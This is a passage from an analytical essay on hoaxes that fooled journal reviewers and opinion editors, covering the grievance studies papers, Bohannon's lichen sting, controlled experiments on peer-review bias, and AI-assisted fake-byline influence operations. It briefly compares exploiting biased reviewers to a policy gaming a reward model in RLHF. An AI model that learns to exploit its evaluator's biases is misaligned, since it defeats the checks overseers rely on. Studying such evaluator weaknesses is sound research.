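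Lagerspetz is more optimistic and sees the case, one of roughly 1,500 retractions a year, as evidence that the scientific community eventually catches fraud. But journalists and a mocking Twitter account did much to expose this paper, and they noticed it because of its subject, so a fake on a duller subject might have lasted much longer.

### How often did it work?

When the authors stopped, journals had accepted 7 of their 20 papers and published 4 of those. Another 7 were unresolved, and the authors had abandoned 6. They guessed that with more time, journals would have accepted at least 10, and probably 12.

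Phipps (2018) disputes some of this in *What the ‘grievance studies’ hoax is really about*, writing that editors at one journal had rejected a paper without review, although the authors listed it as one they had been invited to revise. Phipps also objects that the authors called *Hypatia*, a journal of feminist philosophy, "warm" towards a paper that it had turned down three times with very critical reviews. The authors did list all three decisions, as "reject and resubmit", but so far into a long article that few readers will have seen them.

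The success rate depends mostly on what one divides by.

| What is counted | Total | Acceptances | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, by the authors' count | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Final decisions, by Lagerspetz's count | 21 | 7 | 33% |
| Submissions, by Lagerspetz's count | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| All attempts, from a figure Lindsay gave later | 48 | 7 | 15% |

Lindsay gave the figure of 48 on Twitter, and Lagerspetz thinks it includes early failures that the project's website left out. Al-Gharbi puts the success rate at 23%, counting both acceptances and invitations to revise as successes. That rate is hard to reconcile with the authors' statement that "just about anything can be made to work" if its morals are right and it shows knowledge of the literature.

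The journals that rejected the papers tended to be more prominent. Lagerspetz compared impact factors, which measure how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles, and found an average of 0.891 for the journals that accepted a paper and 1.583 for those that rejected one. More selective journals reject a larger share of all submissions, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that better journals recognized the hoaxes.

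Invented data seem to have helped the hoax papers get accepted. Cole (2021), in *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time*, counts five papers with invented data, and journals accepted three of them (60%), compared with four of the other fifteen (27%). The sample is tiny, and if data made no difference, chance alone would put three or more of the five among the seven accepted papers about 21% of the time. Still, the difference is in the expected direction, since editors like to publish new facts. Cole argues that this spoils the experiment, because editors who accept "Dog Park" may want its surprising observations and merely tolerate its politics.

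The authors defended the invented data as a test of quality control. They compared themselves to people who test border guards by presenting fake passports, and said that their data were "preposterous" as well as false. Cole answers that border guards expect fake passports, while reviewers assume that researchers are honest. He adds that the numbers were not so odd, since 10,000 dogs in 1,000 hours is ten an hour, and points to a real study in which researchers spent a year watching dogs mate.

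Results also varied by field. Sociology journals rejected all six submissions they received, according to a count by the sociologist Gabriel Rossman that al-Gharbi quotes, while gender and cultural studies journals accepted, or asked for revisions to, 11 of 15. Rossman concludes that the problem is in fields whose names end in "studies". Al-Gharbi suspects that the authors hadn't learned to write like sociologists, who expect numbers or careful fieldwork. Both could be true. If al-Gharbi is right, the authors had learned to please a particular set of reviewers, and that skill didn't transfer to sociology journals.

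### Milder than advertised

Most people know the papers from the authors' summaries. Cole compared these with the papers and found the summaries consistently more outrageous.

| Paper | The authors' later description | What Cole found in the text |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog Park" | Train men as we train dogs, perhaps with electric collars | "Leashing" and "shocking" men as explicit metaphors for education |
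| "Progressive Stack" | White students chained to the classroom floor | Students invited to sit on the floor or wear light chains, and free to refuse |
| "Hooters" | Treats men's attraction to women as a problem | Customers making crude sexual remarks about waitresses and to them |
| "Fat Bodybuilding" | Celebrates morbid obesity | "Fat" 185 times, "morbid obesity" never |
| "Feminist Mein Kampf" | Part of a chapter by Hitler with buzzwords switched in | A similarity of 0.2% in one plagiarism checker and zero in another |

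"Dog Park" is Cole's best example, because the paper says outright that the dog training is "purely metaphorical". His argument about Hitler is also persuasive, but less so. A plagiarism checker looks for matching words and would miss a paraphrase. Lindsay had also claimed to have kept the structure of Hitler's chapter, so Cole checked that too. He found that the two texts shared five of Hitler's 14 points, all very general, such as the idea that a movement can't succeed by half-measures. A different paper, which a journal rejected, does contain one passage that closely follows *Mein Kampf*.

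A teacher who invites white students to wear light chains is still proposing something very strange, even if the students can refuse, and the authors report that no reviewer asked them to remove the proposal.

Others had noticed the gap earlier. Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018), then at the London School of Economics, found the Hooters paper rather boring. It claimed 99 visits, 10,000 minutes of recorded conversation and over 600 pages of notes, but used them only to describe a little-studied place and suggest a hypothesis about why men like it. They thought the reviewers might be responsible for its many caveats. A writer for The Society Pages also found the papers and reviews far less interesting than the publicity.

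Cole suggests that the authors misremembered, since they had eight or nine weeks to prepare their announcement and probably didn't reread the papers. He calls this speculative. They may instead have been describing the ideas they started with. Lagerspetz notes that the project's website has only the final version of each paper, and that the letters show how much some of them had changed. In an interview that Cole quotes, Lindsay called the training of men "the original point of that paper". If the authors were describing their original ideas, the absurdity was part of what they gave up to get the papers accepted.

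The authors have answered Cole once in print. Cole had argued in 2020 that the retracted bodybuilding article should be reinstated, because calling a paper a hoax only expresses its author's opinion of it. Lindsay, Pluckrose and Boghossian (2021), in *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated*, agreed that the article should be reinstated and that the project shouldn't be understood as hoaxes, but defended their methods. They said their early papers were real hoaxes, which failed, and that they later imitated the existing literature. Cole replied that they had told the *New Statesman* why they "hoaxed journals". This exchange was two years before Cole compared the papers with the summaries, so it doesn't deal with the discrepancies.

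### Ideology, or ordinary papers with invented data?

The authors think reviewers rewarded the papers' politics, and some of the comments do read that way. A reviewer for *Fat Studies* wholeheartedly agreed with most of one paper's argument, and one for *Feminist Theory* was "very sympathetic" to the core arguments of "Feminist Mein Kampf". Another paper argued that artificial intelligence should be programmed with irrational forms of knowledge and then put in charge of humanity. Its reviewers asked only for a shorter text in the journal's format.

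But reviewers' agreement wasn't enough to get a paper published. Another reviewer for *Feminist Theory* was "extremely sympathetic" to the same paper's argument and politics but recommended against publishing it. *Hypatia*'s reviewers liked the "Progressive Stack" project and still wouldn't accept the paper. Al-Gharbi adds that most papers submitted to such journals probably share the editors' outlook and cite the right literature, and that the journals still decline many of them.

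Lagerspetz and Cole favour the other reading, that the revisions had turned the hoaxes into fairly ordinary papers, some of which contained made-up data. This fits "Dog Park" and "Hooters" well. It explains less about the four accepted papers without data, and it hardly fits "Moon Meetings", which the *Journal of Poetry Therapy* accepted without asking for any changes. Lindsay wrote that paper, a rambling monologue in the voice of a bitter divorced feminist, in under six hours with the help of an online generator of teenage angst poetry.

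The authors can reply that this reading condemns the field. They said their papers blended in almost perfectly, and if nobody can tell deliberate rubbish from real scholarship, perhaps the scholarship is rubbish too. The hoax reminded the political scientist Daniel Drezner, whom al-Gharbi quotes, of a story about schoolchildren who programmed a computer to do their homework. The principal let them off because they had needed to master the subject to write the program.

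Drezner's comparison works for arguments but not for data. One of the accepted papers argued that academic hoaxes against social justice scholarship are unethical, and cited relevant work in support. The authors didn't believe it, but the philosopher Justin Weinberg still found it a reasonable synthesis of other people's ideas. "Dog Park", however, reports observations that never happened, and anyone who relied on them would be misled, however normal the paper looks.

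The revisions probably made some papers better and also made false claims harder to recognise. This is awkward for the study of reward hacking, because either change could raise the acceptance rate. An observer who saw only the journals' decisions couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better papers.

### The missing control group

The authors could have tested their interpretation. Al-Gharbi suggests writing a second set of papers that use the same theories but contain sincere arguments and accurate data. He expects journals would have accepted more of these, which would mean that reviewers respond to quality. Submitting equally flimsy papers with the opposite politics, as Sokal proposed, would have measured the effect of ideology. Researchers have run such experiments on peer review since at least the 1970s.

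Lindsay didn't think the project needed controls. "What on earth would a control group be for", he asked Ngo (2018), in *Writers Behind ‘Grievance Studies Scandal’ Address Criticisms*, when the project was testing grievance studies and not all scholarship. He added that the rejected papers could serve in place of a control, since the authors could see why journals had turned them down. The rejections were useful for learning, but they can't isolate the effect of politics, because the rejected papers differed from the accepted ones in topic, quality, journal and much else. In their reply to Cole, the authors also gave a practical reason for having no controls, namely that rigorous scholarship takes several months to produce.

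The political scientist Yascha Mounk offered a better defence. He argued that the authors had never promised statistics and had set out only to show that nonsense could get into these journals. One success is enough to prove that, so no control group is needed. But the authors claimed much more. They called on universities to review whole areas of study, including sociology by name, although no sociology journal had accepted any of their papers.

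Even the modest claim needs at least one accepted paper that is plainly nonsense. "Dog Park" is false, but the reviewers would have had to visit the parks to find out. "Moon Meetings" is probably the best candidate, since nobody spent long on it and no reviewer improved it. But it's partly a poem, so it raises the same problem as Ern Malley's poems.

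## Mass stings and controlled tests of peer review

A single accepted hoax doesn't show whether the reviewers were biased in its favor or barely read it, because they could accept it in either case. The reviewers who passed Tremblay's pun about petrol could have shared Maffesoli's taste or not read the article. A full test needs three versions of a paper.

| Evaluator | Sound paper | Flawed paper | Flawed paper with bait |
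|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Biased | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Absent | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Real evaluators fall somewhere between these types, but a successful hoax gives a result only for the last column.

The difference between absent and biased review also matters for training an AI model, although this parallel doesn't come from the literature on peer review. A policy learns from differences between scores, so it learns nothing from an evaluator that gives every answer the same score. Although absent review lets more rubbish into print, a policy can learn to exploit only a biased evaluator.

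### Papers that nobody read

In 2005 three graduate students at MIT used SCIgen, a program that generates random computer science papers, to write a submission to the World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics. The organisers assigned three reviewers and accepted the paper even though none of them sent in an opinion, so its acceptance can't be explained by the reviewers liking its style.

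Mark Shrime, then a graduate student at Harvard, sent 37 medical journals a randomly generated article about chocolate breakfast cereal, credited to "Pinkerton LeBrain" and Orson Welles, and 17 accepted it. In 2016 Christoph Bartneck, who knew little nuclear physics, used his phone's autocomplete to write a paper on the subject. A physics conference accepted it within three hours and asked for a registration fee of $1,099. Retraction Watch's *May the sting be with you* (2017) describes a Star Wars-themed paper that the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic placed in three journals. Neuroskeptic thought this showed that some journals calling themselves peer-reviewed have "no meaningful peer review at all", but not that scientific publishing was broken.

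None of these hoaxers had to study an editor's taste or revise anything.

### Bohannon's lichen papers

John Bohannon, a correspondent for the journal *Science*, tested for missing peer review on a much larger scale in 2013. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) reports that he wanted a paper that was "credible but mundane" but had errors so grave that any competent reviewer should reject it. He wrote a template in which molecule X from lichen species Y slows the growth of cancer cell Z. A computer program filled in the blanks, so each journal got a different paper with the same scientific content. The listed authors were fictitious, such as Ocorrafoo Cobange of the Wassee Institute of Medicine. The data didn't support the conclusion, but National Geographic (2013) reports that the paper presented the drug as ready for immediate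 testing on patients.

Bohannon sent the papers to 304 open-access journals that charge authors a fee. By the time he published his results, 157 had accepted a paper and 98 had rejected one, an acceptance rate of 62% among journals that had reached a decision. Another 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to be abandoned.

Only 106 journals showed any sign of having reviewed the paper, so at least 149 of the 255 decisions involved no visible review. Reviewers at just 36 journals commented on any of its scientific problems, and the editors at 16 of those accepted the paper anyway.

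The sting exposed three kinds of failure. Most of the journals had no working evaluator. At about 70 others, somebody reviewed the paper but missed what was wrong with it. At 16, the reviewers found the problems but the editors ignored their reviews.

### What the fees do

A journal that charges authors earns money when it accepts a paper and usually nothing when it rejects one, and careful reviewing takes time. Readers and libraries pay for a subscription journal and may cancel if it prints nonsense. Hawkes (2013), in *Spoof research paper is accepted by 157 journals*, quotes Bohannon's description of "an emerging Wild West in academic publishing", in which new journals profit because authors pay.

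The 16 editors who overrode their reviewers are the best evidence in the sting that money mattered. Better reviewers wouldn't have helped in those cases. Retraction Watch also mentions that when "Cobange" himself told one editor that the paper was fatally flawed and should be retracted, the editor replied that a correction would do.

But the 98 journals that rejected the paper charged fees too. One of them, *PLOS ONE*, checked that the study met its requirements before sending it to reviewers, and was the only journal to ask about the treatment of the animals that had supplied the cells. It rejected the paper two weeks later. Bohannon chose his targets from two lists. Among publishers that finished reviewing, 82% of those on a blacklist of suspected "predatory" publishers accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the Directory of Open Access Journals. A journal that charges fees has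 a reason to accept bad papers, but it probably also has a reason to reject them if it has a reputation to protect.

Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so his figures can't show that charging fees made journals more likely to accept bad papers. Harnad (2013), in *The Science "Sting" and Pre-Green Fee-Based Fool's Gold*, pointed out that showing this would require submissions to subscription journals of similar age and standing, though he expected the fee-charging journals to do worse in that comparison too. Bohannon told Retraction Watch that he had planned such a comparison but dropped it because traditional journals can take more than a year to decide. He said he made no claim about which kind of journal was better.

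Critics responded by pointing to embarrassing papers in subscription journals. Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the publisher of *PLOS ONE*, cited a much-criticised 2010 paper on arsenic in DNA that *Science* itself had published. These are single cases, like Sokal's, and are weak evidence of how often subscription journals fail.

Bohannon also didn't send a sound paper for comparison, so the sting didn't measure how much the journals screened. If they would have accepted a good lichen study 62% of the time, they weren't screening at all, while a rate of 95% would mean they were screening a little. The first seems closer to the truth for many of these journals, given how few of them reviewed anything.

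### Results that suit the reviewer

Testing for bias requires a controlled comparison of the kind Sokal proposed in 2017. Mahoney had already run one in *Publication Prejudices* (1977), with 75 guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which championed behaviourist psychology.

Mahoney asked reviewers to referee a short paper about an invented experiment, in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles and then stopped getting them. Some psychologists thought that such rewards would make children lose interest in the puzzles, and behaviourists mostly denied it. Every reviewer got the same introduction and methods. One group saw results that suited behaviourists. For another, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves so that the same data went against them. A third group saw no results. Two more groups saw ambiguous results, one with a behaviourist interpretation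 and the other with an anti-behaviourist one. Mahoney received 67 reviews and scored their recommendations from 0 (reject) to 6 (accept).

The paper also contained an unintentional mistake. It described the experimenters dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible.

| Version | Reviews | Rating of methods | Recommendation | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome results | 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
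| Unwelcome results | 14 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, welcome interpretation | 13 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, unwelcome interpretation | 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Reviewers rated identical methods much lower when they led to an answer the reviewers disliked. They also checked less when they liked the answer. Only 3 of 12 noticed the mistake in the welcome version, compared with 10 of 14 in the unwelcome one. Sokal suspected the same of the *Social Text* editors. Bias and absent review can therefore overlap, because the same person may barely read a paper they agree with but closely read one they don't.

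The ambiguous versions give the hoaxers' theory less support. A behaviourist interpretation didn't make up for mixed data, and papers with one did slightly worse than those with a hostile interpretation, though the difference could easily be chance. The reviewers wanted favourable data and paid little attention to the author's interpretation of it.

The experiment is small, and the difference in who noticed the mistake is barely statistically significant. Mahoney inferred the reviewers' outlook from the journal they worked for, and he didn't test any opponents of behaviourism. A behaviourist who had read many studies with one result also had some reason to doubt a study with the opposite result and to suspect its methods. That doesn't excuse the reviewers' treatment of the eight children, who were in both versions.

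### Positive results

Orthopaedic surgeon Seth Leopold and his team ran a larger test in 2008 and 2009 and published the results in 2010. They wrote two versions of a report on an invented trial of antibiotics after surgery. An extra day of antibiotics made a difference in one version and none in the other. Either result would have been useful to surgeons. The team planted the same five errors in both versions and randomly assigned 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals to read one of them. Of these, 210 sent in reviews.

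Reviewers recommended publishing the positive version 97.3% of the time and the no-difference version 80.0% of the time. Although the methods sections were identical, reviewers gave them an average mark of 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the no-difference version. They found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version.

Even when reviewers disliked the result, they found only about one in six of the planted errors. When they liked it, their bias halved that rate to about one in twelve.

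Most of the effect came from one of the two journals. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that at the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% the no-difference version. At the other journal the figures were 97% and 90%, a gap that was not statistically significant. The reviewers knew that they might receive a test manuscript that year, which may have made them more careful.

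Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) had found no such bias in real submissions to the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, which accepted positive and non-positive studies at similar rates. They suspected that researchers were failing to submit their negative results. Both findings can be right. If researchers submit negative studies only when they are especially good, the journal could accept them at a similar rate even though reviewers are harder on negative results. Editors may also correct for their reviewers. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how reviewers behave, while the journal's final decisions are better judged from its records.

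In *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026) asked 687 academics and 113 students to rate the quality of a study from 1 to 7 based on its abstract. They varied the sample size, whether the main result was statistically significant, and whether one of the numbers was inconsistent with the others. The ratings showed no detectable preference for significant results. A sample of 540 instead of 54 raised the rating by a quarter of a point. Three of the 393 people who saw the inconsistent number pointed it out.

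Psychologists may have become warier of positive results since so many failed to replicate. But the participants were rating an abstract in a survey, in 2020 or soon after, and no journal's decision depended on their ratings. Rating quality also differs from recommending publication, since a reviewer might think a study with a null result was well done but too uninteresting to publish.

Augusteijn and colleagues also describe an older experiment, by Atkinson and others, in which reviewers were a third as likely to reject a paper if its results were statistically significant. Many who rejected the other versions believed their reason was the design, which was the same in every version. So asking evaluators what influences them is a poor way to find their biases. Mahoney's reviewers also overestimated how much they would agree with one another, predicting a correlation of about 0.72 between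 their recommendations when the actual figure was 0.30.

### Famous authors

The best-known study of how authors' prestige affects peer review lacked proper controls. In 1982 Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 articles that psychology journals had already published, replaced the authors and their prestigious departments with invented ones, and resubmitted them to the same journals. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts that only 3 of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. The journals rejected eight of the nine undetected papers, often for "serious methodological flaws".

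Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, lists what else had changed in Peters and Ceci's resubmissions. The papers were up to 32 months older and had different reviewers. The new affiliations, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", were odd as well as modest. The journals also normally rejected about 80% of submissions, and at that rate chance alone would produce eight or more rejections out of nine about 44% of the time. Peters and Ceci had planned to run the reverse test too, submitting rejected papers under famous names, but had to stop when the journals discovered the study.

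*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) came much closer to isolating the effect of an author's name. Two of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper together. Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Inoua was a little-known researcher at the same institute. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, so that the name couldn't affect who agreed. Those who agreed then received the paper with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name, and sent back 313 reports.

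Of the reviewers who saw Inoua's name on the paper, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's. The shares who wanted to accept it outright or after minor revisions were 10%, 24% and 59%, respectively.

Boudreau argues that reviewers may be right to consider reputation, because nobody can observe a paper's true quality during review, and good researchers tend to write good papers. That could explain part of the gap. But reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more that the data supported the conclusions, which they could have judged from the paper itself.

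Huber and colleagues tested one paper at one journal, and they told reviewers that the reports would be part of a study, though not what it was about. A Nobel laureate's name is also about as strong a signal of status as an author's name can be. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) tested weaker signals in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. They had 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rate abstracts that differed in the author's country and university, and found little sign that either mattered.

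In a 2025 field experiment, Timothy Pleskac and others had every submission to an academic conference reviewed both with and without the authors' names. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* reports that reviewers who saw the names favored papers with senior coauthors and were harsher on Asian authors than on white ones. The two sets of reviews agreed on only 40% of the top submissions, but some of that disagreement was ordinary noise between reviewers.

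### Which kinds of bait have evidence behind them

There is also some evidence that padding works. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (2025), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues describe a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. They lengthened reviews with text that added no information, and people rated the longer versions as better. These people were judging reviews, not papers, but the same weakness leads reward models to favour long answers.

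The bait in the famous hoaxes has much more uneven backing.

| Bait | Example from a hoax | Controlled evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The author's standing | Sokal's job as a physicist | Strong for a Nobel laureate, weak for a university's name |
| Positive findings | The invented data in "Dog Park" | Clear at one orthopaedic journal, absent in Augusteijn and colleagues' survey |
| Agreement with the reviewer's theory | Tremblay's imitation of Maffesoli | Mahoney's small experiment |
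| Agreement with the reviewer's politics | Sokal's conclusion, the grievance studies papers | None in these experiments |
| Citing or praising the editor's circle | Sokal's nineteen mentions of Aronowitz | None in these experiments |

The evidence that political agreement helps a paper get accepted is therefore mostly anecdotal, although the hoaxers thought it helped them most. The grievance studies hoaxers could have tested this, but they had no control group. Mahoney's results make political bias plausible, because behaviourists defending their theory are not so different from activists defending a cause. They also suggest that a hoaxer would do better to invent agreeable findings than to add an agreeable conclusion.

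The experiments also don't show that peer review is useless. Boudreau reviewed 52 published studies and concluded that it filters out unacceptable papers fairly well but is much less good at ranking good ones. Bohannon's journals failed at filtering. The two results are compatible because most of the studies Boudreau reviewed took place at journals, conferences and funding agencies that had reviewers, while many of the journals that accepted the lichen paper apparently had none.

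## Planted opinion pieces and invented journalists

Opinion editors work faster than journal reviewers and want different things. They look for a topical column with an argument that readers will enjoy or at least enjoy disputing, a writer with some standing to make it, and copy that needs little editing. A deceiver can offer all of this without knowing much about the subject, and chatbots now do much of the writing.

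Some of these deceivers are hoaxers like Sokal, who wanted everybody to know what he had done. Others want money or political influence and hope nobody ever finds out.

### Fake tan and the Communist Manifesto

On 11 May 2023 the Irish Times published an online column headlined "Irish women's obsession with fake tan is problematic". According to IrishCentral, it described the widespread use of tanning products as cultural appropriation at odds with Ireland's "progressive" image. The supposed author was Adriana Acosta-Cortez. According to her biography in ITV News' *Irish Times apology over apparent artificial intelligence composed article* (2023), she was a 29-year-old healthcare administrator from Ecuador who lived in north Dublin. She also supplied a photo.

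In *A message from the Editor* (2023), Ruadhán Mac Cormaic, editor of The Irish Times, wrote that the hoaxer had dealt with the opinion desk for several days, accepting edits, offering personal anecdotes and sending links to relevant research. The desk took all of it in good faith. The article took an argument about tanning that other countries had already had and applied it to Ireland. Mac Cormaic also described the paper's founding principles, which include attention to the needs of minorities, and promised to keep making space for writers from under-represented communities, the kind of writer the hoaxer had pretended to be.

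Mac Cormaic admitted to "a gap in our pre-publication procedures", and evidently nobody had confirmed that Acosta-Cortez existed. The afternoon after the column appeared, several readers on social media questioned her name and photo, and by about 5.30pm the paper had taken it down. ABS-CBN News reported that the column had by then become the second most-read item on the paper's website. The hoaxer later told the Guardian that GPT-4 had written about 80% of it.

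The editors had some evidence that their author was serious. Someone who answers emails, takes edits and finds sources has usually put in hours of work, and few people would do that for a joke. But this is evidence of sincerity only as long as the work is hard, and it had recently become very easy to fake, because a chatbot can revise a column and suggest an anecdote in seconds.

The column is weak evidence that the Irish Times would print nonsense, since people had made the same argument sincerely elsewhere. But the hoaxer invented its author, an immigrant from Ecuador describing how Irish tanning habits look to her. Readers relied on her being real and couldn't check that by examining the argument, so Fish's complaint about abused trust is stronger here than it was against Sokal. We don't know whether the byline got the column accepted, because the hoaxer didn't send the same text under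 the name of, say, a male student from Cork.

The second hoax, in late 2024, targeted a magazine with the opposite politics, American Reformer, which is published online for conservative Christians. James Lindsay, one of the three grievance studies hoaxers, had come to think that part of the American right was behaving like the left-wing academics he had mocked, and he wanted to test this. He wrote on his website, New Discourses, that he had taken "a couple thousand words" from the *Communist Manifesto* and lightly modified them into an attack on liberalism, which he knew this part of the right hated.

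American Reformer published the essay in mid-November under the name "Marcus Carlson". Religion News Service (2024) compared its opening, "A rising spirit is haunting America: the spirit of a true Christian Right", with that of The Communist Manifesto, where Marx and Engels describe a spectre haunting Europe, the spectre of communism.

Lindsay documented this hoax better than "Feminist Mein Kampf", whose resemblance to Hitler's chapter Cole disputed. New Discourses' *CM for CN Appendix Docs* (2024) sets the submitted text beside the original, passage by passage, so readers can judge how close the two are. It also includes the first draft, in which Lindsay had swapped the words and concepts.

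Lindsay revealed the hoax in early December. According to Reason, a reader also pointed out the source to the magazine. American Reformer left the essay online and added a note that it was still a reasonable collection of some ideas on the New Right.

The magazine has a point against Lindsay's reasoning that, because nothing is more "woke" than the *Manifesto*, a magazine that prints it must be woke too. Replacing the oppressed workers with Christians and their oppressors with liberals changes the essay's claims, and the editors may sincerely agree with the new ones. Many movements have told their followers that they are many, that a corrupt elite rules them and that they should rise up. The hoax still shows that the editors either missed or didn't mind one of the most famous opening lines in political writing, and that they printed an unknown author without finding out who he was.

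Lindsay has now fooled editors on both the left and the right, so the weakness is probably not limited to one side. But these hoaxes were not the controlled test that Sokal proposed, because nobody sent American Reformer a reworked tract praising liberalism or the Irish Times a column by an invented conservative.

### Commentators for hire by nobody knows whom

In July 2020 the Daily Beast, an American news site, exposed a network of at least 19 invented commentators on the Middle East. In about a year the network had placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications, including the Washington Examiner and Newsmax. The pieces praised the United Arab Emirates and called for a harder line against Iran, which suited many of the conservative outlets that ran them. The commentators had job titles, social media accounts and profile photos, some stolen from strangers and others computer-generated.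 The Daily Beast didn't establish who ran the network.

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed an operation from the other side of the same conflict and named it "Bogus Bylines". Its accounts appeared to originate in Iran, and the people using them had invented seven Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names.

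*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators fitted each article to its target outlet. They gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked it to assess the draft against the outlet's submission guidelines. After ChatGPT suggested revisions and the operators approved them, they asked it for a covering email to the editor. They typed their requests in Persian, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

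Sokal had to work out his editors' taste for himself, and the grievance studies authors had to wait weeks or months for each set of reviews. The Iranian operators had a stand-in for the editor that responded immediately and kept no record of bad pitches. OpenAI doesn't compare this with AI training, but the stand-in did roughly what a reward model does in RLHF. In both cases, the producer benefits only to the extent that the stand-in predicts the real evaluator's judgment. Submission guidelines are public, which must have made editors' judgments easier to predict.

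The operators took as much care over the invented authors. They used ChatGPT to write a professional biography for "Michael Harrison" and gave him accounts on Medium, X and Facebook. "Ervin B. Hoskins" was presented as an American freelance writer, with accounts on four networks. An editor who searched for either name would have found earlier articles and matching profiles, so each published article made the next one easier to place. The topic was also timely. The first known article dates from July 2025, and output rose in March 2026, just after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

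Some evidence against these authors was public before October. The platforms' information about Hoskins's accounts indicated activity from Iran, and Meta removed his Instagram account in August. Iran Journal adds that the name Michael Harrison had come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. But only an editor who was already suspicious would have looked for any of this, and a quick search to confirm that the writer was real would probably have been reassuring.

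Mina retells the Washington Post's account of how one Hoskins column reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly paper in Florida. The publisher, David Adlerstein, got the column from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. He found it thoughtful and right for his readers, and he didn't check the author because he knew PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice says it knew nothing of the deception. Adlerstein's confidence was reasonable if PeaceVoice had verified its writers. Readers could in turn suppose that the newspaper had, but neither gatekeeper had established who wrote the column.

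### How many editors did they fool?

The number of outlets is uncertain. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the Washington Post's coverage, gives at least 20, while *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) gives "roughly a dozen". Both attribute their figure to OpenAI.

The total of a hundred articles also overstates how many editors accepted one. It includes articles that one outlet republished from another, so a single acceptance could count several times. Some articles appeared on the community pages of Daily Kos, a left-wing American site, where users can post without the advance scrutiny that staff articles get, so the operators had no gatekeeper to fool there. With 12 outlets the average is about eight articles each, and with 20 it is five, so much of the total must have come from outlets that had already taken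 at least one.

Placing articles in real publications was worth the effort because it gave the operators access to a large audience. One outlet that ran their articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, while the batches of social media comments they also generated attracted few likes or replies.

It is less clear how much AI helped. The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI believes AI gave such operators more scale, efficiency, fluency and editorial ability. Antoniuk also quotes OpenAI as saying that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", though AI made some of the work easier. The 2020 network supports the second description.

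| | 2020 network | "Bogus Bylines" |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | At least 19 | 7 |
| Articles | More than 90 | Nearly 100 |
| Outlets | 46 | About 12, or at least 20 |
| Known period | About a year | About 15 months |
| Chatbot | None known | ChatGPT |

The operators who used a chatbot published about as many articles as those who didn't, and in fewer places. They may have needed far fewer people, but nobody outside the operations knows how many worked on either one. Two cases also can't show whether the chatbot helped, since the operators may have had different aims and budgets.

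Mina points out that the Iranian articles weren't necessarily false. A column can criticise American policy fairly and still hide who commissioned it. OpenAI's report describes a Russian operation that went much further. Its operators set up a research centre on India's relations with Latin America and recruited people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was original research by these employees, so an editor could have checked every fact in such a study without discovering the deception.

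An earlier Chinese case was less elaborate. Fox News reported that a user generated long Spanish articles disparaging the United States, and that mainstream Latin American outlets published them. Some listed a Chinese company as their author. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) calls the operation "Sponsored Discontent". If the company paid for the space, as the name suggests, the outlets' taste mattered less than their price, and they resemble the journals that accepted Bohannon's lichen paper more than they resemble *Social Text*.

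### Freelancers who wanted the fee

Other invented writers seem to have had no political agenda. In August 2025 the British trade publication Press Gazette reported that at least six publications had removed articles by a freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard, who probably didn't exist. Two were personal essays in Business Insider, one about having a first child at 45. Another, in Wired, was about couples who marry inside video games such as Minecraft, a typical subject for the magazine.

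Wired published an account of its mistake. An editor became suspicious when Blanchard couldn't supply the details needed for the payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. Two AI detectors classified the story as probably written by a human. The magazine concluded that it was fabricated only after examining its contents more closely, and admitted that it had skipped its usual fact-checking. Blanchard had less success with a better story, pitched to Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called Dispatch. It was about a former mining town in Colorado where people secretly trained to investigate deaths, but Furedi couldn't find any sign that the town existed.

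Unlike Blanchard, the journalist impersonated in a 2026 hoax was real. On 19 June, the news section of *Science* published "Your heartbeat quietly shapes how your brain processes information" under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist. Williams hadn't written it. An impostor had used her name and past articles, and had pitched a subject she might well have chosen.

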